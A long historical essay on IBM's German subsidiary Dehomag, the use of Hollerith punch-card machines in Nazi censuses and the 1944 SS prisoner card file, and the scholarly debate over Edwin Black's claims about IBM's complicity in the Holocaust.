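# IBM punch cards in Nazi Germany and the question of technology companies' complicity

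## The punch card machines and IBM's German subsidiary

Nazi Germany used punch card machines in its censuses and administration, and late in the war the SS used them in concentration camps. Most of the machines came from Dehomag (Deutsche Hollerith-Maschinen GmbH), a Berlin company majority-owned by International Business Machines (IBM) of New York. In 2001 the American journalist Edwin Black argued in *IBM and the Holocaust* that IBM's headquarters had been a knowing partner in the persecution and murder of Europe's Jews, and that the regime had relied on the machines to find Jews.

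Many historians accept that IBM profited from the dictatorship. They disagree about how much the machines mattered to the genocide, and about how much IBM's managers in New York knew and controlled. Both arguments depend on what information a punch card held and who owned the machine that read it.

### From paper form to printed total

Herman Hollerith, an engineer who had worked for the US Census Bureau, invented the punch card system in the 1880s to make counting census forms less tedious. Clerks working by hand had to go through millions of forms once to count the farmers, again to count the widowers, and a third time to count the farmers who were widowers. With Hollerith's system, they copied each form once onto a card that a machine could read, and each new question then required only another run of the cards.

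Before the forms are copied onto cards, the statistical office draws up a code that gives each possible answer to every question a number. A clerk reads the form, finds the number and presses a key on a punching machine, which cuts a hole in the card. The column shows which question the hole answers, and the row shows the answer. With ten rows, numbered 0 to 9, one column is enough for a question with up to ten answers. An age or an occupation takes two or more columns.

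In Hollerith's first machine, according to The Conversation's *How the US census kickstarted America's computing industry*, pins pressed against the card, and each pin that passed through a hole closed an electrical circuit and advanced a counter by one. The card of a white male farmer, for example, advanced three counters.

By the 1930s, two machines read the cards. The sorter read one column at a time. Metal brushes made contact through the hole, and the card dropped into the pocket for the digit the hole represented. The tabulator then counted the cards in each pile and printed the totals. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum has both machines in its collection. "Hollerith machine" is the usual name for any of this equipment.

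Census tabulation counts people by category, such as religion by district, and produces totals without a list of names. To identify a person from a punched card, someone needs a name on the card or a number that leads to a file of names.

### The card of 1933

Germany held a census on 16 June 1933, less than five months after Hitler became chancellor. Earlier governments had planned it for 1930 but repeatedly postponed it during the Depression, according to the encyclopedia article *1939 German census*. Each household filled in a paper list with the name, sex, age, marital status, religion, citizenship, mother tongue and occupation of everyone present. The 1925 census had collected the same information, according to the official introduction, *Die Bevölkerung des Deutschen Reichs nach den Ergebnissen der Volkszählung 1933*, so the Nazis did not introduce the question about religion. The question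 about place of birth was new and reflected the regime's interests. Achim Gercke, later of the Reich Genealogical Office, had insisted on it for the study of "population-biological questions".

State statistical offices processed nearly all the returns. Prussia, with about three-fifths of the population, hired Dehomag to do the work under a contract that Black puts at 1.35 million Reichsmarks. The company rented a hall in Berlin and hired and trained some 900 temporary workers. About 450 of them punched 150 cards an hour each, towards a daily quota of 450,000. Black counts 41 million cards, one for each Prussian, though the official tables add up to 39.9 million people. Either figure implies about ninety working days at that quota, consistent with the government's four-month deadline for preliminary results. The full evaluation took until 1936. The Statistisches Reichsamt's *Die Ergebnisse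 der Volks-, Berufs- und Betriebszählung vom 16. Juni 1933* (1935) announced a set of eighteen volumes and some 7,000 pages.

A facsimile of the card is in the collection of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum. It has 60 columns, each with punch positions for the digits 0 to 9, and lists 28 categories along one edge, including district, age, religion, occupation and number of children. Dehomag had increased the number of columns from its standard 45 to fit all this information, and Black quotes a company newsletter in which it offered to expand to 80 "for political reasons".

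Column 22 of the card recorded religion. A clerk punched hole 1 for a Protestant, hole 2 for a Catholic and hole 3 for a Jew. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's photograph *German women at work in the offices of the German Census Bureau* shows the same code for Jews on an instruction board.

To find out where the Jews of Prussia lived, operators would run every card through the sorters on column 22, and the 361,826 cards with hole 3 would collect in one pocket. At 25,000 cards an hour, the speed Dehomag's founder boasted of, this would take a single sorter about 1,600 hours, so meeting a deadline of a few months would require many sorters running at once.

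The operators would then sort this much smaller pile by the district columns, and the tabulator would count the cards for each district: 160,564 for Berlin, 52,426 for the Rhine Province, 46,923 for Hesse-Nassau. These figures are from the official table, *Die Bevölkerung des Deutschen Reichs nach der Religionszugehörigkeit 1933 und 1925*.

Sorting the same cards by their occupation columns produces a different table. *Die wirtschaftliche und soziale Stellung der jüdischen Bevölkerung 1933 und 1939*, from German History in Documents and Images, gives the national version. Of 240,600 Jews in work, 147,300 (61.2 per cent) were in trade and transport, compared with 18.5 per cent of the whole working population.

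According to Black, Dehomag's staff also filled out a separate "Jewish counting card" for Jews, which recorded their place of birth, and processed these cards apart from the others. The preface to a 1936 volume of Statistik des Deutschen Reichs confirms that the Reich Statistical Office published a special count of Jews in a separate part.

The main card almost certainly carried no name. Neither Black nor the museum mentions one among the categories, and a name was unlikely to fit, because the 28 categories shared sixty columns, about two each, and a surname needs at least one column per letter. The names stayed on paper, in the household lists and in the population registers, the files of residents and addresses that local authorities and police kept for their own purposes.

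Black nonetheless writes of this census that officials could now target Jews "by individual name", but nothing in his description of the card supports this. An official could learn from the cards that about 26,000 Jews lived in the Berlin district of Wilmersdorf, 13.54 per cent of its inhabitants, but not their names or addresses.

### Half a million or two million

The published count from the 1933 census was 499,682 Jews in Germany, or 0.77 per cent of a population of 65.2 million. That was a fall of about 11.5 per cent since 1925, according to *German Jews Estimated Less Than 500,000*, a JTA news report of the time. Some summaries of Black's book wrongly say that the census raised the official estimate from half a million to two million.

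The figure counts people who stated their religion as Jewish on the household list, so the German tables call them *Glaubensjuden*, Jews by faith. When Bavaria's statisticians released the state's count, they said it did not cover "members of the Jewish race", according to JTA's *Bavaria Jews Dwindle from 49,145 in 1925 to 41,939 Last Year*.

Black's own text is somewhat more careful than the summaries. He gives the figure of half a million Jews, then cites a June 1935 claim by Leonardo Conti, an Interior Ministry official, that Germany had more than 1.5 million "racial" Jews. Conti meant people of Jewish descent, whatever their faith. Black presents this number as a product of Dehomag's counting methods, but the 1933 household list had no question about parents or grandparents, so no sorting of the answers could have identified people by descent. The census included no question on grandparents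 until 1939.

The figure of two million comes from the speech Hitler gave at Nuremberg on 15 September 1935, when the new race laws were introduced. He said that a nation of 65 million deserved no less respect than "the arbitrariness of 2 million persons". Black thinks Hitler meant Jews, and that the number was an updated Hollerith result.

Hitler was very probably talking about Lithuanians. According to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's catalogue entry for a newsreel of the speech, *Ufa Tonwoche* (1935), he was speaking about Memel, a territory with a large German population that Lithuania had annexed in 1923. *Herr Hitler's Speeches* (1935), in The Spectator, also connected the remark about 65 million Germans with Memel. Lithuania had somewhat over two million inhabitants, so the figure does not belong in the history of the census.

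### Machines for rent, cards for sale

Dehomag leased its machines to customers and serviced them. It sold the cards, generally in lots of 10,000 and often printed with the name of the customer's project. According to Black, customers could get the cards nowhere else. They therefore paid for every batch of work as well as for the machines, and a customer that fell out with Dehomag would soon have had machines it could not use.

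Demand for Dehomag's cards and machines was heavy. In 1935 the company began printing cards in Germany instead of shipping them from America. Each press turned out 65,000 cards in an eight-hour shift. Within two years Dehomag had 59 presses, enough for nearly four million cards a shift, but it was still two years behind on its orders for machines.

It also brought out a new tabulator, the D 11, which could compute interest for banks. The museum's catalogue lists the D 11 as the model used to process the 1933 census. If Black is right that it came out around 1935, it could have been used only in the last stages of that work.

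Dehomag was closely involved in each job because a tabulator was useless until someone had decided what every column on the card meant. The company's engineers drew a trial card in pen and pencil, agreed on the columns and codes with the customer, and then trained the customer's staff. An office that had a punching machine but no sorter could pay one of Dehomag's service bureaus to sort its cards.

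Black's argument about complicity (responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits) is strongest here. Unlike someone who sells a typewriter, who need not know what the buyer will write on it, whoever at Dehomag laid out column 22 knew that hole 3 marked a person as Jewish. Engineers in Berlin knew this in 1933, eight years before the mass murder began, but how much IBM's headquarters in New York knew is a separate question.

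### Who owned Dehomag

Dehomag was originally German-owned. Willy Heidinger, an adding machine salesman, licensed Hollerith's patents in 1910 and founded the company, with a few relatives as token shareholders. He leased the machines to German customers and paid Hollerith's American firm royalties and a share of the business. Hollerith sold that firm in 1911, and it became part of the Computing-Tabulating-Recording Company, or CTR. Thomas J. Watson, a former cash register salesman, joined CTR as general manager in 1914 and renamed it IBM in 1924.

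Heidinger lost control of his company, Dehomag, during the German inflation of the early 1920s. Dehomag owed CTR $104,000 and could pay only in marks, which were collapsing in value. Black dates the crisis to 1922 and converts the debt to 450 billion marks, but that implies a rate of more than four million marks to the dollar, which the mark did not reach until the summer of 1923, the year the takeover went through. According to Black, Watson gave Heidinger a choice between bankruptcy and handing over shares. Watson first asked for 51 per cent, then raised the demand to 90 as Dehomag's position got worse, and Heidinger gave in.

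CTR bought about 90 per cent of Dehomag, and Heidinger kept about 10 per cent. He could hold his shares only while he worked for Dehomag and could sell them only to IBM. Some accounts say that CTR bought Dehomag "outright", which is wrong about the shares but, given these restrictions, nearly right about control, at least until the war.

By 1933 Dehomag brought in more than half of IBM's overseas income, according to Black, although it was only one of some seventy foreign subsidiaries and branches. That year, while other foreign firms were leaving Germany, Watson merged it with IBM's smaller German firms into a new company, also named Dehomag, and raised IBM's investment from 400,000 Reichsmarks to more than 7 million. About a million of this was spent on land in Berlin and IBM's first German factory. The company was renamed IBM Deutschland in 1949.

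### How the subject became public

The German historians Götz Aly and Karl Heinz Roth documented the Nazi use of censuses and punch cards in *Die restlose Erfassung* (roughly, "complete registration") in 1984. Ten years later, Luebke and Milton's *Locating the victim* (1994) gave English-speaking readers an overview in a journal of computing history. The same journal then published a rebuttal, Kistermann's *Locating the victims* (1997), which examined the censuses of 1925, 1933 and 1939 and argued that the German authorities had not used their results in the Holocaust. The dispute was several years old when Black's book, published in forty countries at once in February 2001, brought it to a mass readership. Black credits Sybil Milton, co-author of the 1994 article, with prompting his research. The historian Saul Friedländer, who reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Times (2001), remarked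 that the issue was "not new", and that Aly and Roth appeared in Black's notes and bibliography but nowhere in his text. Aly and Roth's study was published in English in 2004 as *The Nazi Census*.

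## How far the machines helped the Nazis find, deport and exploit their victims

Black thinks automation helps explain how the Nazis murdered so many millions so quickly. "The Holocaust would still have occurred without IBM," he writes in his introduction, through bullets, death marches and persecution administered on paper. Three pages earlier, however, he calls Dehomag's technical help "indispensable". Gabriel Schoenfeld, who reviewed the book for the New York Times, asked in what sense it could have been indispensable if the killing would have gone ahead anyway. Ginsburg (2006), in *Edwin Black; IBM and the Holocaust*, quotes both passages and sides with Schoenfeld.

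Black has a partial answer. He calls the help indispensable to "the automation of human destruction", which could be true even if the Nazis could have murdered their victims without the machines. On this reading, the claim can be tested by asking whether the machines led the Germans to people they would otherwise have missed or found much later.

Black's argument is strongest for people who were on no synagogue's membership list. The Nazis defined Jews by their grandparents, so the definition also covered converts, the children of converts and people of no religion. Aly and Roth had already argued that the SS needed total registration to reach them all. The historian Michael Kater reviewed their study in *Order as a Premise for Destruction* and found that they had shown how order "by punchcard prepared the path to Auschwitz".

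Critics reply that a sorting machine cannot find out anything about people. Kistermann based this argument on the German censuses, and the historian Michael Allen based it on the files of the security police. David Cesarani, reviewing Black's book in Times Higher Education, accepted that the machines counted Jews and helped run camps and railways, but wrote that they "only processed faster the existing data that humans collected".

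### The grandparents' card of 1939

The census of 17 May 1939 asked about grandparents, so it is the best place to look for people whom only a census could expose. At a meeting on 12 July 1937, with Adolf Eichmann present, the Gestapo and the SD (the intelligence service of the SS) had demanded an extra card giving the religion of all four grandparents. According to *1939 German census*, they also postponed their own planned register of Jews until after the census.

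Every household filled in this supplementary card and returned it in a sealed envelope. Officials threatened heavy penalties for false answers and promised to use the information only for statistics. People wrote their names, dates of birth, addresses, ancestry and degrees on the card, which was a paper form rather than a punch card, as Zimmermann explains in *Die Ergänzungskarten für Angaben über Abstammung und Vorbildung der Volkszählung* for the German Federal Archives.

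Unlike the 1933 census, the 1939 census gave the state a file of names. The cards from households where at least one person had a Jewish grandparent formed what the Bundesarchiv's *Memorial Book* calls a "Reich Index of Jews and Mixed-Race Jews". Most of these cards survive, and they name about 277,500 people of Jewish descent in some 130,000 households. The Bundesarchiv now uses them to trace the dead.

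The index gave the regime fewer new names than its size suggests. Within Germany's borders of early 1938, the census counted 233,846 people as "full Jews", which generally meant they had three or four Jewish grandparents. Of these, 213,930 were Jews by religion, and most of them would already have been on a congregation's membership list. The question about grandparents therefore exposed about 20,000 more, roughly one in twelve of the "full Jews". Another 84,674 people had one or two Jewish grandparents. Black stresses the census's importance for finding this highly assimilated group, but the Nazis exempted most of them from deportation.

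Whether the police used the cards for deportation lists depends largely on when other agencies received them. Jutta Wietog found in her 2001 study of the Nazi censuses that statisticians worked on the cards until March 1941 and until then answered only individual enquiries from other agencies. The cards went to the local registration offices that spring, before the mass deportations from Germany began on 18 October 1941. During 1942 they went to the Reich Genealogical Office, which dealt with proofs of ancestry.

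Aly, by contrast, had written that officials copied the grandparents' religion into the police registers at once. Friedländer wrote that local police marked the census cards with a "J" and sent copies of the lists to the SD. Wietog rejected this account and suspected a confusion with the *Volkskartei*, a separate police file that the regime set up in 1939.

The police registration offices had the cards for about five months before the first mass transports left. This timing does not quite support Zimmermann, who concludes that the cards' late arrival makes it "rather unlikely" that they served to prepare the deportations, and that nobody has proved they did. Larry Frohman, in *Population Registration in Germany, 1842–1945* (2020), cites an order of 31 March 1941 from the head of the SS that opened the cards for comparison with the population registers. A clerk who found a Jewish grandparent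 on a card and nothing in the register could correct the register, and a deportation list drawn from it that autumn might then include someone the police would have missed. How often this happened is unknown, but the order makes it hard to maintain, as Kistermann did, that the authorities made no use of the census in the Holocaust.

Even so, the index was a paper register compiled from handwritten cards, and the Hollerith machines did not produce it. They turned the answers on those cards into totals, which could help an official judge how large an operation to plan. If anything, the statistical work delayed the police, because it kept the cards out of their offices for almost two years.

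Friedländer, in *Was IBM Good For the Jews?*, therefore conceded too much to Black about Germany itself. He had no doubt that the Hollerith system had identified Jews by ancestry there, and he thought the resulting lists were "probably" the basis of the deportations. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Hollerith Machine* reproduces a text, credited to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, that also names the register from the 1939 census as one of the sources of deportation lists. Yet the museum's own encyclopaedia says that locating victims did not rely on modern technology. The two statements are compatible if the police worked from the paper cards.

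### Registers kept by hand

Kurt Horstmann, a department head at West Germany's Federal Statistical Office, thought the SD could have found the same information more easily in residents' registers, civil registries and wage-tax files. He was not a neutral witness, since according to Kater he also praised Friedrich Burgdörfer, a statistician who had been especially keen to register every Jew in Germany and Austria, as "untarnished as a human being". But the files he listed did exist, and the police could use them without a census.

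People in Germany had to report to the local registration office when they moved, and a national ordinance of January 1938 made the rules uniform. Frohman treats the limits of paper records as central to the history of these registers and objects to seeing them primarily as instruments of the Holocaust. The *Volkskartei* (people's card index) grouped people by year of birth, largely so that the state could find soldiers and workers. In 1943 Martin Bormann, the head of the Nazi Party's chancellery, calculated that suspending it would free about three thousand people for other duties.

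Another file, more directly connected to the persecution, was the security police's index of the Reich's non-German inhabitants. Allen, whom Ginsburg quotes, found that it did not use Hollerith cards. Officials compared it by hand with the police files of Jewish identity cards, and statisticians then fixed black tabs to the cards of Jews. A tab on the edge of a card can partly replace a sorting machine, because a clerk can see at a glance which cards to pull.

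The police could also make Jews register themselves. In Vienna in autumn 1939, the Jewish community had to record its members' names, addresses and dates of birth, apparently at Eichmann's instigation. For this reason, the historians Gudrun Exner and Peter Schimany think it highly probable that nobody in Austria misused the census to compile transport lists. Elsewhere, according to the Holocaust Memorial Museum, the Germans and their collaborators used Jewish communities' membership records, tax files and, for converts, parish registers. They also relied on neighbours, who often showed them where Jews lived.

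### The Netherlands and France

Black's main comparison is between two occupied countries, the Netherlands, where about 73 per cent of the Jews died, and France, where about 25 per cent did. The Netherlands had what he calls "a well-entrenched Hollerith infrastructure". France had machines too, but René Carmille, who ran the Vichy government's statistical service and secretly worked for the Resistance, sabotaged the operation and never delivered the lists of Jews. According to Bernstein (2001), in the New York Times review *'I.B.M. and the Holocaust'*, Black holds IBM morally responsible for the difference.

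According to Black, IBM sold the Netherlands 132 million punch cards. That is about fifteen for each of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants, so most of the cards must have served accounting and other business unrelated to registering Jews.

The Netherlands also had unusually complete civil registration. Kater, following Aly and Roth, describes Dutch statisticians who were proud of this system and willingly made it available to the Germans. This is good evidence that registration led to deaths, but weaker evidence about the role of Hollerith machines, because a complete register is dangerous even when clerks search it by hand. The comparison with France cannot separate the effect of the register from that of the machines.

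The countries also differed in other ways. Bernstein mentions national character, the division of France into two zones and the terrain. Cesarani adds the nature of the two occupations and the timing of the deportations. With only two countries and at least half a dozen differences between them, no one can infer the effect of the machines from the death rates.

Friedländer found a better test by comparing foreign and French Jews within France. He wrote that the deportation of the foreigners was "quasi-total", while most French Jews escaped. If the lack of punch card lists had saved Jews in France, it should have saved both groups.

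Foreigners made up roughly two-fifths of the Jews in France in 1940 and about two-thirds of those deported. With an overall death rate of 25 per cent, this means that around two-fifths of the foreigners died, so "quasi-total" is wrong. The objection still holds, because foreign Jews died at about three times the rate of Jews with French citizenship. Vichy's greater readiness to hand over foreigners can explain this gap between two groups in the same country, but Carmille's sabotage cannot. The police evidently found the foreigners' names and addresses without his machines.

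### The East

Most victims lived in countries where this comparison would not make sense. About 4.5 million of the six million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered came from Poland, the Baltic countries and the Soviet Union, according to the Holocaust Memorial Museum. Many lived in towns and villages where most people were Jewish, so the Germans could find them simply by going there. According to Friedländer, the occupiers usually ordered the Jews to report to a certain place at a certain time, and they did.

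Warsaw is the partial exception. The Germans ordered a census of the city's Jews on 28 October 1939 and had the results within two days, a speed Friedländer attributes, probably, to Hollerith machines. The inference is shaky, since clerks can count a few hundred thousand people by hand from household forms if only totals are needed. The museum doubts that such machines would have been available in the region. In any case, Friedländer accepts that the Germans used the census to ration food and conscript labour, but not that they needed it for the deportations. When those began on 22 July 1942, the Jewish police, under German orders, chased 6,000 people a day to the assembly square rather than working through an alphabetical list.

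The pace of deportations from Germany and Warsaw fits poorly with Black's argument about speed. Between 18 October and the end of 1941, the Nazis deported just over 28,100 people from Germany, where they had two censuses and good registers. At the rate Friedländer gives, they deported as many from Warsaw in five days. The supply of trains and the capacity of the killing sites probably set the pace, and better lists would not have changed either.

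### The SS card file of 1944

The SS recorded individual concentration camp prisoners on punch cards. The SS Main Economic and Administrative Office (WVHA), which ran the camps, had been responsible for assigning prisoners to arms factories and other employers since 1942. In early 1944, its camp administration decided to create a central Hollerith punch-card file of every prisoner fit for work. The Arolsen Archives, a German archive on Nazi persecution, have reconstructed how the file worked.

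In each main camp, prisoners in a Hollerith department copied each inmate's age, nationality, training, work experience and current labour detail from the existing registration cards onto a paper worksheet. Buchenwald had 37 prisoners on this job in December 1944. The worksheets carried a prisoner number but no name. They went to an institute in Berlin under Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, where staff turned each entry into a number and punched it into a card with 80 columns. Hole 2 in column 6 meant a woman, and hole 1 in column 7 meant an unmarried prisoner. Each camp had a code, from 01 for Auschwitz to 12 for Stutthof.

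In the museum's example, an official looking for tailors could then have the machine pick out every card with that occupation and list the prisoners by camp and number. This is the one well-documented case in which Hollerith cards represented identifiable victims. The cards were meant to help the SS exploit people it already held, often by working them to death.

The card file did not work well. Sachsenhausen's department opened in July 1944 and most of the others in August. Prisoners died or moved between camps so often that the institute could not keep up. At first the camps reported changes daily, but from November they did so only every two weeks, and by December some new arrivals got no card. Almost all the work stopped in February 1945. The Arolsen Archives conclude that the file "was never fully functional". Karl Sommer, who had headed the WVHA's labour office, told the court at Nuremberg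 that the file had come too late and that not all camps had taken part. As a defendant he had reason to play it down, but the missed arrivals and slower reports support his account.

The *Häftlingskartei des SS-Wirtschaftsverwaltungs-Hauptamtes* has 148,782 surviving worksheets, according to the catalogue of EHRI, a European network of Holocaust archives. The SS had 27,351 of these, fewer than one in five, drawn up for Jews. Researchers have recovered more than 123,000 of the missing names by comparing the worksheets with other documents.

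Black's statement that virtually every camp had a Hollerith department is close to the truth for the main camps in the last months of the war. It is misleading if applied to the whole genocide, because most of the victims were dead before the first department opened. Early in his book, Black describes how Rudolf Cheim, who worked for the labour service leader at Bergen-Belsen, came to understand that the Hollerith system was sorting and transporting hundreds of thousands of people. Bergen-Belsen's department was the last to start, in December 1944, and operated for perhaps three months.

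The headquarters of the camp system may have used Hollerith machines earlier. The museum says the headquarters introduced the technology in 1942, while the Arolsen Archives date the decision to 1944. Both dates could be right if the headquarters used machines for its own statistics before it tried to put every prisoner on a card. But the museum cites no document for 1942, and the surviving worksheets all date from 1944 and 1945.

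How the machines were used at Dachau is still less clear. The camp had a building known as the Hollerith bunker, and the historian Omer Bartov wrote that the machines there only calculated the wages of SS staff. Black replied that no document or testimony supported this, and the newspaper that had published Bartov's review printed Black's letter without a rebuttal. Bartov's explanation should therefore carry no weight, but rejecting it does not show that the machines processed prisoners before 1944.

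### What Black's critics withdrew

Black has obtained written retractions from at least two critics, and they differ greatly in how much they bear on the evidence. In *An Open Letter about IBM and the Holocaust* (2002), Baumel retracted much of her Jerusalem Report article. She said she had never found evidence of sloppy research or factual errors in what Black wrote about the machines, and that she knew of no document for the payroll story. She accepted that she had misread him as claiming that the Holocaust could not have happened without IBM. She also admitted that she had not spoken to any of the book's advance readers, although her article had reported their opinions.

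These are serious admissions about the article. They refute a common misreading of Black and one weak argument about Dachau. They do not affect the case that Kistermann, Allen and Friedländer made from the censuses, the police files and the round-ups, and Baumel could not retract the claims of the historians she had quoted.

The German historian Christian Römmer, who had studied the WVHA file, wrote that almost everything in Black's two chapters on it was "incorrect and manipulative" and "absolutely unusable for scientific purposes". He withdrew the whole sentence in Römmer (2021), *Retraction*. He said that he had never had evidence of manipulation, and he answered his own charge that the chapters were unusable by listing universities where Black had lectured. He gave no reason for withdrawing "incorrect", and he revised no date, number or finding about the file. The retraction is a reason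 not to quote Römmer's verdict on Black, but it does not change the Arolsen Archives' account of the file.

Black also has a supporter in David Luebke, a historian who had worked on the subject before him. Luebke, who read the manuscript before publication, called the book "important and path-breaking" and said that it exposed how the Nazis had used Hollerith technology "to facilitate the destruction of European Jewry". Most of his praise, however, was for Black's account of how IBM courted the regime and fought to keep control of its German subsidiary. In 1994, Luebke and Sybil Milton had written that the technology in no sense caused the "final solution", that its precise role remained "a matter of speculation", and that the firmest evidence concerned camp labour.

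## What IBM's New York headquarters knew, controlled and is responsible for

IBM's responsibility for Dehomag's work depends on how much its New York managers knew about it and what they could have done to stop it.

Black thinks IBM's New York headquarters knew what was happening and was in charge. In *A Guide for Journalists Contacting IBM*, on his book's website, he says IBM organised the Holocaust "directly from New York" until America entered the war in December 1941, then coordinated with the Nazis through overseas offices. In *IBM's Role in the Holocaust* (2012), he adds that IBM and its president, Thomas J. Watson, "committed genocide by any standard", for money rather than out of antisemitism. He is more careful in a text in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Nazi Party*, where he says IBM knew some of what was happening every day, but "the worst of it IBM preferred not to know". This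 fits badly with a charge of genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a people under the convention Black cites. It fits complicity better, because someone who deliberately avoids finding out may still share the blame.

Several historians accept that IBM was greedy but reject the claim that it was a partner of the Nazis. Cesarani, in Times Higher Education, thought Black had proved "that capitalism is amoral" but that Black's own findings disproved a "strategic alliance" with the Nazis. Friedländer found Watson "impervious to the moral dimension" of his German business, but doubted the evidence that IBM's New York headquarters ran it during the war. Henry Ashby Turner, a Yale historian of German big business, judged Black's book "all but worthless as a historical study". Neal (2008) quotes Turner in *What did IBM know?*, a student essay that follows up many of Black's footnotes.

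IBM says it had lost control of Dehomag. ChannelPartner's *IBM* printed the statement the company sent its staff in February 2001. In it, IBM condemned anything that had contributed to the Nazis' crimes and said that Dehomag came under Nazi control "prior to and during World War II". IBM added that most records were lost or destroyed, and that it had given the relevant ones it still held to New York University and Hohenheim University. When Black published new material in 2002, IBM saw no proof in it and denied withholding documents.

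The point about lost records is only partly persuasive, because even if other records are missing, the New York papers are enough to follow the fight over Dehomag closely. According to NYU Libraries' *IBM European Business Archive*, they fill fourteen boxes and are open to researchers. They include telegrams, transcripts of telephone calls and the travel reports of Harrison Chauncey, the lawyer who negotiated for IBM in Berlin.

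### 1933 to 1939: persecution in public

Watson must have known that Germany was persecuting its Jews. American newspapers reported the boycott of Jewish shops in 1933, the race laws of 1935 and Kristallnacht, the pogrom of November 1938. He also visited Germany at least six times between October 1933 and the end of 1938, according to the *Complaint* that Thomas Grossman and four other survivors filed against IBM in 2001. The complaint is one side's untested case, but it cites company letters and government files to support much of what it alleges.

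Watson's letters are better evidence than his travels. He wrote to Hjalmar Schacht, Hitler's economics minister, that he felt "friendship and admiration for Germany", and warned that the regime's image abroad was damaging its economy. The complaint says he was referring to the regime's policies on race and religion. It dates the letter to 1934 in one place and about 1937 in another.

After Kristallnacht, Watson wrote to Hitler. He warned of "a loss of good will" that would make trade difficult, and asked him to consider "applying the Golden Rule in dealing with these minorities". Whoever wrote the letter therefore knew about the persecution. It had the wrong address and came back unopened, according to American Heritage's *Hitler and IBM* (2001), a sceptical review of Black's book. IBM sent it again some months later. Black suspects that Watson got the address wrong on purpose, to have a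 protest on file without offending anyone. Neal objects that Black's footnote shows only that the letter was posted.

New York also had some idea of what the machines were for. When Dehomag opened its Berlin factory in January 1934, Heidinger said in his speech that the company was recording "the individual characteristics of every single member of the nation". He said the data would help the nation's "physician", evidently Hitler, to find and correct whatever was diseased. Watson's representative, Walter Dickson Jones, attended the ceremony and sent Watson his impressions two days later, and Watson congratulated Heidinger. The complaint does not show that Watson read the speech. But Harold Carter, who investigated IBM for the US Justice Department during the war, found that headquarters kept lists of its foreign customers, showing how many cards they used and for what purposes.

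Watson had firm control of Dehomag in these years. Its 1934 by-laws let the shareholders, which in practice meant IBM, overrule the board. In March 1938 the German managers still needed Watson's approval to construct a building for apprentices, storage and a bomb shelter. American Heritage is therefore wrong that the Nazis had ended his open involvement in Dehomag by the summer of 1937.

He used this control to keep money away from the German treasury. By 1935 it was almost impossible to take profits out of Germany, so IBM arranged royalties and loans with its subsidiary. The royalties counted as costs, which reduced the subsidiary's recorded profit. Cesarani says IBM avoided German corporate tax from 1934 to 1938, and that Heidinger, who owned a tenth of the booming subsidiary, grew furious at having to accept "losses" every year.

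Cesarani treats the scheme as evidence against an alliance, because Watson was systematically deceiving the Nazi authorities. The deception does show that he felt no loyalty to them, but a supplier can cheat a government on tax and still give it everything it orders. Running the scheme from New York also required watching Dehomag's business closely.

The medal Hitler gave Watson is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Watson received the Merit Cross of the German Eagle with Star in June 1937, when he was in Berlin for the congress of the International Chamber of Commerce as its president. Black thinks the award was partly for punch cards, while IBM says it was for Watson's role in international economic relations. Friedman, in *Hitler's Willing Executives* (2001), a review otherwise favourable to Black, points out that Hitler also gave medals to Henry Ford and James Mooney of General Motors.

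Cesarani's main complaint is that Black judges all this by hindsight. He calls this "backshadowing", the critic Michael André Bernstein's term for judging people as if they should have known what was coming. Black writes that Hitler openly promised to "decimate European Jewry" when he came to power, so Watson should have known by 1934 that he was dealing with a programme to destroy the Jews. Yet in 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Hitler, and some 10,000 Jewish refugees decided to go back to Germany. Cesarani also rejects Black's claims that 60,000 Jews were imprisoned in April 1933 and that a worldwide boycott had "virtually crippled" the German economy by 1938. Historians agree that the boycott had little effect.

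These are serious errors, and they all make Watson look worse. Correcting them refutes the idea that he should have foreseen the gas chambers in 1934, but it does not excuse him over the persecution of the 1930s, which was his customer's declared policy and about which he had written to Hitler.

### 1939 to 1941: the fight for Dehomag

IBM's New York headquarters kept dealing with Dehomag after the war in Europe began. On 9 September 1939, eight days after the invasion of Poland, Dehomag's general manager, Hermann Rottke, asked Watson for alphabetizers, machines that could handle letters as well as numbers. In the letter, which the History News Network quotes, he thanked Watson for agreeing that summer to supply machines from IBM's factory in Endicott, New York. Such dealings were legal because America was neutral. In May 1940 J. W. Schotte, IBM's general manager for Europe, wrote in a confidential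 report that the German War Ministry was using "a large amount of punched card equipment".

Watson sent his medal back in June 1940, after Germany had overrun the Netherlands and invaded France. He told Hitler that his government's policies were "contrary to the causes for which I have been working". Black regards the return as a show for the American public, and Cesarani also attributes it to public outrage. Ford and Charles Lindbergh kept their medals, as Neal observes. Returning the medal hurt IBM, which nearly lost Dehomag, and the Germans seized its machines in France. Rottke wrote to Heidinger about "this stupid step" and blamed it on Jewish refugees around Watson.

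In August three high-ranking Nazi officials joined Dehomag's board. American Heritage calls this a putsch, while the complaint says Watson approved the change under pressure from the German government. IBM's phrase about Nazi control "prior to" the war makes some sense if it means the war America joined in December 1941, but it does not describe the 1930s.

Heidinger and the regime now wanted the Americans out, and Chauncey spent much of 1940 and 1941 negotiating over the shares. IBM had already made "loans" to Rottke and another director, Karl Hummel, so that Dehomag would appear to be complying with the policy of "Germanization". Heidinger later complained that the Americans had negotiated "merely for the sake of form". In a review of Black's book, the business historian Lars Heide called this the "key conflict" and accused Black of not examining it. The journal's publisher, Burgess (2003),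 issued a correction because the book covers the conflict at length.

The fight undermines both Black's picture of an alliance and IBM's picture of a company that simply had its subsidiary taken away. Watson kept Dehomag because he wanted it, but selling it would have left the machines in place and given the regime complete control of them. Exports are a better test of what the New York headquarters could have refused to do. According to Friedman, the 132 million cards IBM sold to the Netherlands came from the United States in 1941, when Germany already occupied the Netherlands.

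IBM's role in Poland could be worse than its role in Germany. In The Village Voice's *The IBM Link to Auschwitz* (2002), Black writes that IBM's New York headquarters set up a special subsidiary in Poland shortly after the invasion and at first supervised it directly. The subsidiary, Watson Business Machines, served the railways and printed cards near the Warsaw ghetto. His team relied on newly found Nazi documents and Polish eyewitnesses, according to The Village Voice's *Final Solutions*. If he is right, IBM not only stayed in Germany after it became a dictatorship but also opened a new business in a country Germany had just conquered.

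Black makes a similar claim about the Netherlands. He says that a letter of 10 June 1941 confirms that headquarters directly managed a Dutch subsidiary "set up in 1940 to identify and liquidate the Jews of Holland". The letter may well prove that headquarters managed the subsidiary, but it cannot prove that the subsidiary was set up for that purpose, because in 1940 the Nazis had not yet decided to murder the Dutch Jews.

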